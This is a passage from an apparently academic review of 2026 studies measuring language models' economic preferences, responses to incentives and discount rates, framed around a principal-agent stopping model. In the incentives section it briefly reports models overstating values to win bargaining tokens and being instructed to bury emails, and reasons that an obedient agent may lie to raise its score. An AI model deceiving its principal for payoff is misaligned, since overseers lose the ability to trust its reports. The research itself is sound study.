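In nearly all of this work, however, the models only stated their preferences, and their answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. One experiment let models choose between a short version of a job and one exactly twice as long, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some jobs were tedious, like sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like writing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of output, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. This gap tended to be larger in models with greater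 general ability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58, which could be chance, among the nine that don't.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the question-and-answer site Quora, but Wang and colleagues added some of their own, which they call "leisure" questions. To make them, they let models write about anything, then had a model invent questions that would call for such writing. The free writing was mostly contemplative, often about memory or attention. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to the other kinds. Models avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgments, and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

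Wang and colleagues compare their design to an incentive-compatible one, because a model that misstates its preference has to do the task it likes less. But this gives the model a reason to answer truthfully only if it cares which task it does. The leisure result also has a simpler explanation, which is that a network that readily writes about memory when left alone may also readily pick the question that leads there. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for any stable disposition to choose, which covers this case, but a delegation model needs more than a stable disposition.

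The order of the options also strongly affected the models' choices. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. When choosing between professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or about 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, favoured the first by 196. A principal who applied the correction for Sonnet 4.5's bias to Sonnet 4.6 would have made the newer model's bias worse.

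Position bias also complicates the finding that more capable models are more coherent. On the Quora-style questions, cycles became rarer with ability (a correlation of −0.67), and the trend mostly survived when Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias. On the professional tasks, the same exclusion shrank the correlation to −0.25 across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models, because a model swayed by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, but some of the improvement may then come from reading both options properly rather than from firmer preferences.

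### A stable order with unstable strength

A delegation model depends on how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another, which Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the usual sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities. If the model must answer with a single letter, A or B, this rule is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores as utilities. Buchanan and Foster could therefore calculate the strength of a preference directly from the scores of seven open-weight models. For five closed models, they estimated it mostly from repeated answers.

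Every question offered investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The researchers scored the answers on six properties of rational choice, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Property | What the model must do | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the options offered | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
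| Transitivity | Avoid cycles | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as an option gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models are mostly consistent about which portfolio is better, but their judgments of how much better depend on details that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster see little harm in the low reflexivity scores themselves, because a model that always picks the first of two identical portfolios loses nothing. Position matters more when the portfolios differ slightly. Among the open-weight models, it decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was plainly better, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those in which the two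 were about equally good.

In Guo's model, the agent stops when continuing and stopping are worth the same to it. If position and wording matter most in close decisions, they would matter most when the agent decides whether to stop, which would complicate delegation.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is worth

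V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Consider a risky portfolio returning 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, and a safe one returning 5% with a standard deviation of 15%. The formula favours the risky one if β is below 5/750, or about 0.0067. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.0031, would usually take it, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, would usually take the safe one. Someone who handed over her savings without mentioning risk would be choosing an attitude to risk along with the model.

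A principal could also train an attitude into the agent. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the finished model further) towards two chosen values of β. On portfolios that the training hadn't included, a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456 and a target of 0.0001 produced 0.000087. If the same worked for η, the principal could give the agent her own ratio and remove the cause of the continuation bias. But the model only gave one-letter answers about portfolios, so the experiment doesn't show that the attitude would carry over to an agent running a project.

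### Wording, reasoning and roles

Some of these estimates shifted substantially when only the wording changed. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the original question, 0.0002 with the same figures in a compact format, and 0.0058 with a neutral rewording. By the formula, it would favour the safe portfolio above with the original question and the risky one with the other two versions. Gemma 4 31B's β, by contrast, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 throughout.

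Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering also lowered its β, from 0.0091 to 0.0050. An agent deciding whether to abandon a project would normally reason first, so a preference measured from a single-letter answer may not be the one it acts on. In all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, the estimated position bias was larger with reasoning. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found less bias in models trained to reason. Such training may reduce the bias even if asking for reasoning doesn't, though the models also differed in other ways.

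An assigned role can change a model's preferences altogether. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the choices models made among thousands of tasks, first as the default Assistant and then in roles set by the prompt. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so predicting the evil persona's preferences from the Assistant's would have been slightly worse than guessing.

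Gilg and colleagues did find some overlap between the personas. They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates preferences from a network's internal activity, on the Assistant alone, and it still predicted the evil persona's utilities to some extent, with a correlation of 0.243. By pushing the activity of Gemma 3 27B along or against the direction the probe had found, they could move the chance that the model picked a given task between about 1% and 99%. This is better evidence than choices alone that something inside the model functions as a preference, though what the model prefers depends on the persona. The researchers also looked for a preference common to all the personas, which a single underlying agent might have, and found no clear sign of one.

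These were preferences about tasks, so they don't tell us how far a persona would change an attitude to risk or a benefit-cost ratio.

### Can a principal ask, or instruct?

In Guo's model, news about the project changes the agent's belief but not its payoffs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether beliefs and preferences can be separated this way in language models. They gave medical cases to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5. The models estimated the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate question, chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then inferred the relative payoffs for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's choices.

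Adding the correct probability to the question also changed the implied costs. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. A prediction that corrected the models' beliefs but held the costs fixed did not track the actual improvement (correlation −0.26). Letting the costs change raised the correlation to 0.75. Merely telling such an agent the odds might change how much it values a success.

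When asked about their costs, the models gave answers that matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the fitted costs matched 61% to 82%. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, since Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the same decisions, and some models deferred so often that almost any low cost of deferral would fit. Still, 24% is below the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three actions at random.

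Instructions worked better, but not reliably. When the prompt specified the costs to use, the models usually moved towards them but often stopped short or overshot. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. A principal who writes her own benefit-cost ratio into the prompt may therefore get an agent whose ratio is closer to hers but still different.

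### What the tests can establish

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) acknowledge the results of Mazeika and colleagues but think there is too little evidence to treat language models as textbook economic agents. They note that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next, and that models are trained on economics textbooks. A model could therefore sound like a textbook agent just by repeating what such an agent would say.

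A deeper difficulty is what econometricians call identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. It applies to the fine-tuned Llama, which Buchanan and Foster adjusted until the gaps between its scores for A and B matched their formula. The model passes most of their tests, which could be because it calculates something like V or because it has a large set of response patterns that agree with V on portfolio questions.

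It seems best, then, to treat the tests as descriptions of a trained system's behaviour. They can show where its choices are consistent and predict what it will do in similar situations, which is often what a user wants to know. They don't establish that the system has a utility function and uses it to choose. Yamin and colleagues likewise caution that their method describes behaviour and not the mechanism behind it.

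### What a delegation model needs

Even a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes would not determine when a player would stop the project. In the base example, the principal and the agent both rank a success above a stretch of safe work, and safe work above a fruitless stretch on the project. But the principal would stop at 3.58 and the agent at 5.78, because a success is worth twice as much to the agent.

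One could measure that difference by offering the agent a short spell on a project that ends afterwards regardless of the outcome, and varying the probability that the project is good. Because nothing the agent learns can affect later work, it should be indifferent when that probability is 1/(1 + η), which is 1/4 for an η of 3. If a change of wording moved the indifference point to 1/3, the implied η would be 2, and the predicted stopping time would fall from 5.78 to 4.97.

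How decisively a model answers doesn't measure how much it has at stake. A given difference in V moved the scores of Gemma 4 31B nearly forty times as much as those of Llama 3.1 8B, but this shows only that Gemma answers more decisively. Ratios such as β and η avoid the problem because the overall scale cancels out.

Researchers have measured intensities of this kind for financial risk and diagnostic errors. Mazeika and colleagues measured them for human lives and found that GPT-4o implicitly traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. None of these studies measured how much an agent values a success on a project it is working on. Instability in that value could matter. If η differed between two models by a factor of about 3.7, as the highest and lowest β do, their stopping times in the base example would differ by 2.6, which is more than the continuation bias of 2.20.

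Wang and colleagues come closest to testing the choice to continue. They had models choose between a job and one twice as long, but the models chose before starting, when they had no progress to protect and had learned nothing about their chances. The researchers also gave models up to ten turns of "free time" with a computer and let them end the session whenever they liked. More capable models used more of the turns (a correlation of 0.66). They may have wanted to go on, or they may have been in the habit of taking another turn.

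## Whether those preferences work as incentives

A contract works by tying something the agent wants to something the principal wants. Suppose that trying harder raises an agent's chance of success by Δp and costs it c, and that success brings it something worth u. The agent should try harder when

Δp × u > c,

so a bigger prize should bring more effort, or at least no less. In the same way, Guo's agent works for longer than the principal would because a success is worth more to it. An elicited utility looks like a ready-made u. But a model may rank outcomes consistently when a researcher asks about them and still do nothing to bring the better ones about.

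### Prizes that the models prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and enacting government policies. The utilities they fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the rest, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. Most of these preferences were sensible, according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, but the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

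The models then competed at writing essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each model read in its prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. It did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for one in the bottom third. For example, GPT-5.4 mini might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another to save one cockroach. Three other language models, which didn't know about the prizes, compared the two entries in both orders and chose the winner by majority vote.

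Of 8,400 comparisons, 3,865 had a winner. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of those (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

This could have happened because the judges couldn't recognise better writing, or because the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran other comparisons with the same tasks and the same kind of judging.

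| Version A | Version B | A's share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to try as hard as possible | No plea, same prize | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer, same prize | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome | Ordinary prize, no plea | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

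The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and failure reports by 66, and the models used rarer words. So the models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. On the Bradley-Terry scale, even the top of the interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6%, is about an eighth of the plea's effect.

The plea's effect also rules out an explanation that would have made these results fit the economic model. If effort had no downside for an AI model, it would do its best for any prize it valued at all, and its essays for the pandas and the cockroach would be equally good. But the plea for more effort helped, which it could not have done if the models were already doing their best. They had plenty of room to improve when the prize was the ordinary one, funding for a children's hospital, and preferred outcomes did not get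 them to do so.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too similar. A larger gap in utility did not reliably bring more wins, although the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps had the highest share of wins, 57.3%. A test using only the most extreme pairs might still find an effect. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference.

Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause than when there was no prize, which shows that they took in the sentence about the prize. Zhou and Ackerman left out cases in which a model refused to write, but they chose causes that training had probably taught models to avoid. The worse entries could therefore reflect an incentive, with the model holding back because winning would do harm, or a partial refusal, a trained reaction to harmful material that has nothing to do with winning. Promising to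 fund the harmful cause if the model lost would distinguish the two. A model trying to prevent harm would then write better, while one reacting to the material would still write worse.

### Promises of money, threats and encouragement

Money is a weaker test, because a language model can't spend it and has little reason to believe the offer. Even a rational agent would ignore a payment it could never receive. People promise money in prompts anyway, so several groups have checked whether it helps.

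Economists measure human effort with dull tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models and in some prompts promised pay for each correct answer. The promise had no detectable effect on accuracy. However, the models had little room to improve by trying harder. They got every addition right without the promise, and they solved only a quarter of the sudoku puzzles, probably for lack of ability. The researchers also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, so the models couldn't reason for much longer when promised pay.

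*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed models' scores on difficult academic benchmarks. Results on single questions sometimes changed dramatically, but nobody could predict which questions would benefit. The practice may have a following because someone who tries a threat on one question can easily see a large improvement.

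Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, got a more mixed result with five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable, and models tended to pick the tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with how well the models did, at 0.33 to 0.41. This doesn't show that motivation improved the work, because a model may give low ratings to tasks it can't do, such as counting from 1 to 1 billion, which was one of the tasks in the study.

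Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before the task. Promising $1,000 or threatening punishment raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose that task over another, but improved performance on the task itself for only some models. Discouragement affected performance more consistently. When the researchers described a task as meaningless or futile, the models wrote less and did worse. However, the futility prompt included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could easily have interpreted as permission not to try.

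*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how models behaved when they were not told to act on their preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Preferences and promises thus seem to affect what models choose more than how well the models work. Zhou and Ackerman's null result is a reason for caution about incentives in general, but Guo's agent chooses when to work on the project, not how well, so the result doesn't directly test the decision to stop.

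### Incentives in the rules of a game

Games test choices more directly, because the rules can set exactly what each choice earns. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) compared several kinds of incentive across six models and six simulated settings. In the bargaining game, two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them, so overstating brought a larger share. The penalty for overstating was 0, 80 or 250, and at 250 an agent could never gain by lying. The five reasoning models almost stopped lying at that level, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Llama wasn't working out the trade-off at all.

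Zaman and colleagues measured how steeply behaviour changed with the size of the incentive. The average slope was 0.250 in bargaining and 0.181 in a committee game that also had a competitive reward built in. In the other four settings, where the incentive only restated in words a goal the agent already had, the slopes were between 0.010 and 0.079. They conclude that verbal incentives do nothing unless the task's structure supports them.

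That conclusion is too strong. The paper warns that slopes from different settings are not directly comparable, but it compares verbal and structural incentives across settings. At least two models also did respond in one of the verbal settings, an email inbox where the agent was instructed to bury messages on certain topics. The average slope there was 0.079, but it was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4.

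The models also learned of the structural incentives, including the penalty, by reading about them, and no model could spend its bargaining tokens. Unlike restating a goal, the penalty changed which move scored highest. An agent can respond to such a rule just by working out which move it favours.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured how precisely models can do this. An agent could answer an easy question and earn 0.35, or pay a cost k to look up a safety fact that another agent needed. If it looked up the fact, the team won a prize worth 1 and the agent received a share α of it. Looking it up therefore paid whenever

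α > 0.35 + k.

With k = 0.10, for example, an agent that cared only about its own payoff would switch at a share of 0.45. Across nine values of k, GPT-5.6 Sol switched on average within 0.013 of the predicted share. Nemotron-3 Ultra looked up the fact in none of 405 decisions when its share was 0.05 below the level needed, and in 404 of 405 when it was 0.05 above.

Claude models behaved differently. Fable 5 looked up the fact in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it always compared the payoffs correctly when asked. Its explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fact in only 14.8% of the decisions just below the threshold, but in 46.3% of all the decisions where doing so lowered its payoff. It must therefore have looked up the fact more often when the loss was large than when it was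 small, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed weighting of its own payoff against the other agent's.

Fable's apparent concern for the other agent also did not carry over to the full game, where its partner was another copy of the model instead of a script. In that game, Fable looked up the fact 55.6% of the time when the lookup was free and 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15. A principal setting a contract for Fable could not infer its payoffs from the scores she had announced, and payoffs inferred from one version of the game would have misled her in the other.

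### More resources

If words are weak incentives, a principal might offer an agent something it can use, such as a larger computing budget. Su (2026) argues for such contracts in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*. The paper includes an experiment with 60 tasks that involved scheduling meetings, combining data from tables, answering questions from documents, and planning. Each task ran under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs.

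One comparison changed only the wording of the prompts. Half were neutral, and half told the model that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". With the standard set-up, the success rate was 90.0% with the neutral wording and 86.7% with the persuasive wording, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). Nearly all the failures were among the 15 scheduling tasks, where the models succeeded on 9 with the neutral wording and 8 with the persuasive wording. They solved almost all the other tasks, so the persuasive wording had little room to help there. A test this small could have detected only a large effect.

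The other comparison changed the resources. In the standard set-up, a small DeepSeek model had 1,200 tokens for thinking and one attempt. In the richer one, the more valuable tasks went to a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3,000 tokens. Every task also got an outside check and, if the first attempt failed, a second attempt with feedback. With neutral wording, the success rate on the scheduling tasks rose from 0.60 to 1.00, while the whole set of tasks cost 4.8 times as much.

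Giving a task to the larger model looks like adding capacity rather than providing an incentive. Su's definition requires an incentive to depend on verified results, but tasks went to the larger model because of their value, before any work was done. Only the second attempt depended on results, and the agent got it by failing. The improvement on scheduling also came from a different network, so it does not show that the first one became more motivated. Su acknowledges that the experiment compares words with resources and does not test the full contract.

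In the base example, greater capacity can produce more successes without changing what anyone wants. Suppose the principal gives the agent better tools, which double λ from 0.5 to 1, and the agent works until time 3.58 in either case. The chance that a good project has succeeded by then rises from 83% to 97%. An observer who saw only the successes might wrongly attribute the increase to the agent's motivation.

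Resources count as an incentive only if promising them changes behaviour before they arrive. One could test this by giving an agent a fixed budget for today's task, promising a larger budget tomorrow if today's work passes a check, and seeing whether today's work improves. For the promise to work, the agent would also have to care about tomorrow's budget, a condition Su develops in a theorem about persistence.

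### Agents trained on the contract's payoff

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, did find agents that respond to a contract much as the theory predicts. Their principal pays the agent a share α of the value of its answers. The agent chooses which of two language models to use and how many tokens to spend, neither of which the principal can see. The accuracy of model m rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

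q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the model's best possible accuracy and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the agent's payoff is αq(x) − cx, and its best number of tokens is

x* = (1/k) ln(αMk/c),

plus a fixed number that the model needs before it produces any correct answers. Doubling the share adds (ln 2)/k tokens, or about 131 for Llama 3.2 1B on the mathematics questions they used. The formula has the same shape as Guo's stopping time, in which doubling η adds (ln 2)/λ. Above a certain share, the agent should also switch to the more expensive model.

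Sreenivas and Larson estimated M and k from the models' answers and then trained an agent on the contract for 2,000 rounds. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 0.367, and the trained agent switched at 0.409. For two DeepSeek models, the predicted share was 0.731 and the agent switched at 0.817. The agent also never switched in two pairings where the theory predicted no switch.

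The agent in this experiment, however, was a bandit algorithm, a simple program that tries the options and learns which ones earn the most reward. The language models only answered the questions. The algorithm's training reward was exactly αq(x) − cx, with measured accuracy as q(x), so training pushed it towards the behaviour that the theory predicts. The researchers also gave it α and ln α as inputs because the theory's solution is built from them, but they report similar results without these inputs. When they prompted a strong language model to make the same decisions, it mostly chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

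A developer could train a language model in the same way, by varying the contract and rewarding the model with what it pays. The model would then experience prizes of different sizes, whereas the usual reward is either 1 or 0. This training should produce an agent that responds to contracts like those it trained on, but an agent that had learned only habits might not respond to an unfamiliar contract.

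### Wanting, obeying and imitating

When a stated reward changes a model's behaviour, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may want the reward and act to get it. It may treat the reward as part of its instructions, as a student told to answer in under 200 words might comply without caring about brevity. Or it may be imitating how a motivated person would write, because its pretraining text includes many examples of people with a lot at stake.

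Most of the positive results look more like obedience than a response to incentives. Zhou and Ackerman's plea for effort was itself an instruction. The penalty in the bargaining game and the shares in Malenfant's game gave the model a ranking of its options, and many of the models followed it. In the writing competition, the models were offered a reward but not asked for anything extra, and quality stayed the same.

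Imitation is the more likely explanation of the "world-class" effect, since that prompt offered the model no reward and gave it no new task. Imitation would also explain why promising $1,000 raised reported motivation more reliably than performance. A person offered $1,000 would say they were motivated, and a model can copy that response without performing any better.

There is less evidence that the rewards motivate models. The closest evidence comes from the harmful prizes, Fable's refusal to follow its private payoff, and the donation advice in the study by Slama and colleagues. In each case, the model departed from its assigned task or score, as an agent with its own aims would. But developers train models to avoid harm and keep others safe, so these could also be trained responses to particular situations.

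A researcher could test whether a model wants an outcome or is only obeying instructions by keeping a game's scoring rules the same and changing what the points are for. Suppose the points in Malenfant's game funded an outcome that the model ranks low, and its instructions still told it to score as many as it could. An obedient model would switch at the same share as before, but one that cared about the outcome would become less willing to earn points. To detect imitation, the researcher could describe high stakes vividly without changing the scores. This should change a model's tone and perhaps its effort, but give it no reason to switch at a different share.

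The answer affects what a principal can do about a continuation bias. Suppose the company in the base example tells its agent that a success is worth 8 points, and the agent works until time 5.78. If the agent treats the score as an instruction, the company can announce 4 points instead, and the agent will stop at 3.58, as the company wants. With the score at 8, the company would still have to watch for false reports, because an obedient agent may lie to raise its score, as models did in the bargaining game until the penalty outweighed the gain from lying. If the agent wants successes for their own sake, announcing a lower number changes nothing, and the company needs a limit such as Guo's cutoff rule. If the agent is imitating an enthusiastic researcher, a bigger prize may make its progress reports more enthusiastic without changing when it stops.

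## Whether agents have a discount rate

A promised reward affects an agent only if the agent gives some weight to future payoffs. In Guo's model, both players discount future payoffs at the same rate, r. An AI agent might have a different rate from its principal's, a rate that changes with the wording of the task, or no discount rate at all.

### What impatience does to the stopping time

The following calculation extends the base example by dropping Guo's assumption that the principal and agent have the same discount rate. The principal's rate stays at 0.1, so she would still stop at 3.58. The agent still has an η of 3 and a prior of 0.5, and only its rate varies.

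| Agent's discount rate | Belief at which it quits | Stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0 | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 10.06 |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 5.78 |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 3.58 |
| 1 | 18.2% | 3.01 |
| Growing without limit | 25% | 2.20 |

At a discount rate of 0.5, the agent stops exactly when the principal would, because it values success more than she does and the future less, and the two effects cancel. A more impatient agent stops too early, even though each success is worth twice as much to it as to her. In the limit of extreme impatience, the agent counts only immediate payoffs and quits when the project's average immediate return falls to that of the safe task.

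With unequal rates, the agent works past the principal's stopping time by

(1/λ) ln[ ηₐ(1 + λ/rₐ) / (ηₚ(1 + λ/rₚ)) ],

and a negative result means that it stops early. One stopping time therefore can't tell the principal whether her agent shares her values or is both keener and more impatient than she is.

The principal can lose about as much when the agent stops early as when it stops late. Her gain over safe work is 0.291 if the agent stops at 3.58, 0.268 if it stops at 2.20, and 0.265 if it continues to 5.78. The cutoff rule can't prevent early quitting because it only limits how long the agent works, so she would need to impose a minimum instead. Guo's proof that the cutoff rule is optimal also doesn't directly apply when the players have different discount rates. The proof describes every plan by two discounted amounts of effort, w₁ and w₀, and the players would calculate different amounts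 for the same plan.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Economists usually measure impatience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Under exponential discounting, the kind in Guo's model, the larger sum is worth waiting for if it is more than e^(rt) times the smaller one, where r is the discount rate and t is the extra wait.

*Why wait?* (2026) gives an example with a discount rate of 0.05 and a reward that grows in proportion to the time it is left, so that it is five times as large at time 25 as at time 5. Discounting over the extra 20 units of time divides the reward's value by only 2.72, so waiting is better. Waiting until time 40 also beats collecting at time 5, because the reward is eight times as large and discounting divides its value by 5.75. By the same arithmetic, waiting until time 60 would be worse than collecting at time 5,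 because the reward is 12 times as large but discounting divides its value by 15.6.

To find someone's discount rate, a researcher raises the later sum until the person chooses it over the earlier one. A person who is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a year has a rate of ln 1.05, or about 4.9% a year.

A hyperbolic formula often fits people's choices better than an exponential one. In this formula, a delay of t multiplies a payoff's value by 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a person's choice can reverse as time passes. With k = 0.013 per day, $130 in 30 days is worth about $94 today, so the person would rather take $100 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, they prefer the $130. An exponential discounter never switches, because only the gap between the dates affects their choice. A related model gives immediate rewards extra weight. *Delay-of-Gratification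 as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) mentions this model in adapting the Stanford marshmallow experiments to language models.

An agent of this kind would be hard to delegate to. It might plan a long project and then abandon it, because continuing always means giving up an immediate safe return for a later breakthrough. The principal couldn't rely on the agent's plan even if the agent had described it honestly.

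### What models choose

In *EconEvals* (2026), Fish, Shephard and colleagues gave 16 models choices between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's answers.

The discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means that a single rate explains every choice, all but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80, and GPT-5 scored 0.98. Newer models tended to score higher. Fish and colleagues also tested one change of wording, giving the user one of 36 names. The name had no significant effect on the rates, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation.

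However, a principal can't assume that a new version of her model will have the same discount rate as the old one. The rate rose from 5.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% in its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and fell from 11.4% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9% in Claude 4 Sonnet.

Other tests give less consistent results. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between sooner and later rewards and fitted the hyperbolic formula to the answers. The models' k was below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 or so of a human comparison group. At these rates, the humans would want about $139 in 30 days to give up $100 today, and the models would want between $105 and $113. The models in *EconEvals* would have accepted less than $101. Language models look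 patient in both studies, but the extra money they would want for waiting a month differs between the studies by a factor of five or more.

That gap may come partly from differences between the models and partly from how they were questioned. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, a 4-billion-parameter model became more biased towards immediate rewards, while an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient. As with attitudes to risk, a discount rate measured without such reasoning may not be the one the agent acts on.

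A second experiment by the same group offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and many of the prompts also gave a time horizon. If the horizon is between one and five years, only the six-month option pays in time, so a sensible agent chooses it whatever its discount rate. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the group studied most closely, picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. It mostly chose by the options' position in the prompt, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

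Of the 30 models in this experiment, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini chose the deliverable option 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A principal who sets a deadline needs her agent to work differently when the deadline is near than when it is far away, and a model that only sorts horizons into short and long can't do that well.

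Some evidence suggests that Qwen3-4B has a preference about time that affects its choices. Its internal activity represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, and just before it answers, this ordering reduces to a signal for one option or the other. Pushing the activity of one layer in a "long-term" direction made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher. This looks more like a switch between short-term and long-term answers than a discount rate. But the model had to choose between two options, which would produce a two-way signal in any system.

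*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared the economic choices of reasoning models with those of people. It reports that the models take only limited account of money losing value over time and that, unless told otherwise, they choose the option with the highest expected payout. A model that did this with delayed payments would take the larger sum however long the delay, and would look patient because it had ignored the delay.

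These results probably don't contradict *EconEvals*, which tested mostly large commercial models and asked them to explain their choices. Some small models may have no meaningful discount rate, while the best models answer questions about money as if they had one.

### Whose money, and whose time?

The prompt in *EconEvals* begins "You're making a choice for a user", so the money belongs to someone else. A sensible adviser would compare the offer with the interest the user's $100 would earn in a savings account. A rate of 4% or 5% may therefore be the model's estimate of what money earns, rather than a measure of the model's own patience. A bank adviser's choices about a client's pension likewise don't show how patient the adviser is.

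Another part of the same study supports this reading. Fish and colleagues told 15 models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate, from 1% to 20%, and the models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. A person with a strong dislike of waiting might find it hard to choose by someone else's rate. A principal may therefore be able to write her own r into the instructions, but applying a stated rate to two sums of money is much easier than using it to decide when to abandon a project.

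*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) also phrases its money questions as a user's requests for advice. Asking the model about its own money wouldn't solve the problem, because it has no money and can only answer as a person would. The paper gives delays in days where it can, because "in a year" carries associations that "in 365 days" doesn't.

The delays are also imaginary. A model takes a few seconds to answer a question about money next year, and it never waits for the money. An agent working on a project does use something up, but Carlsmith's point about how models measure time suggests that this may be turns or tokens more than days.

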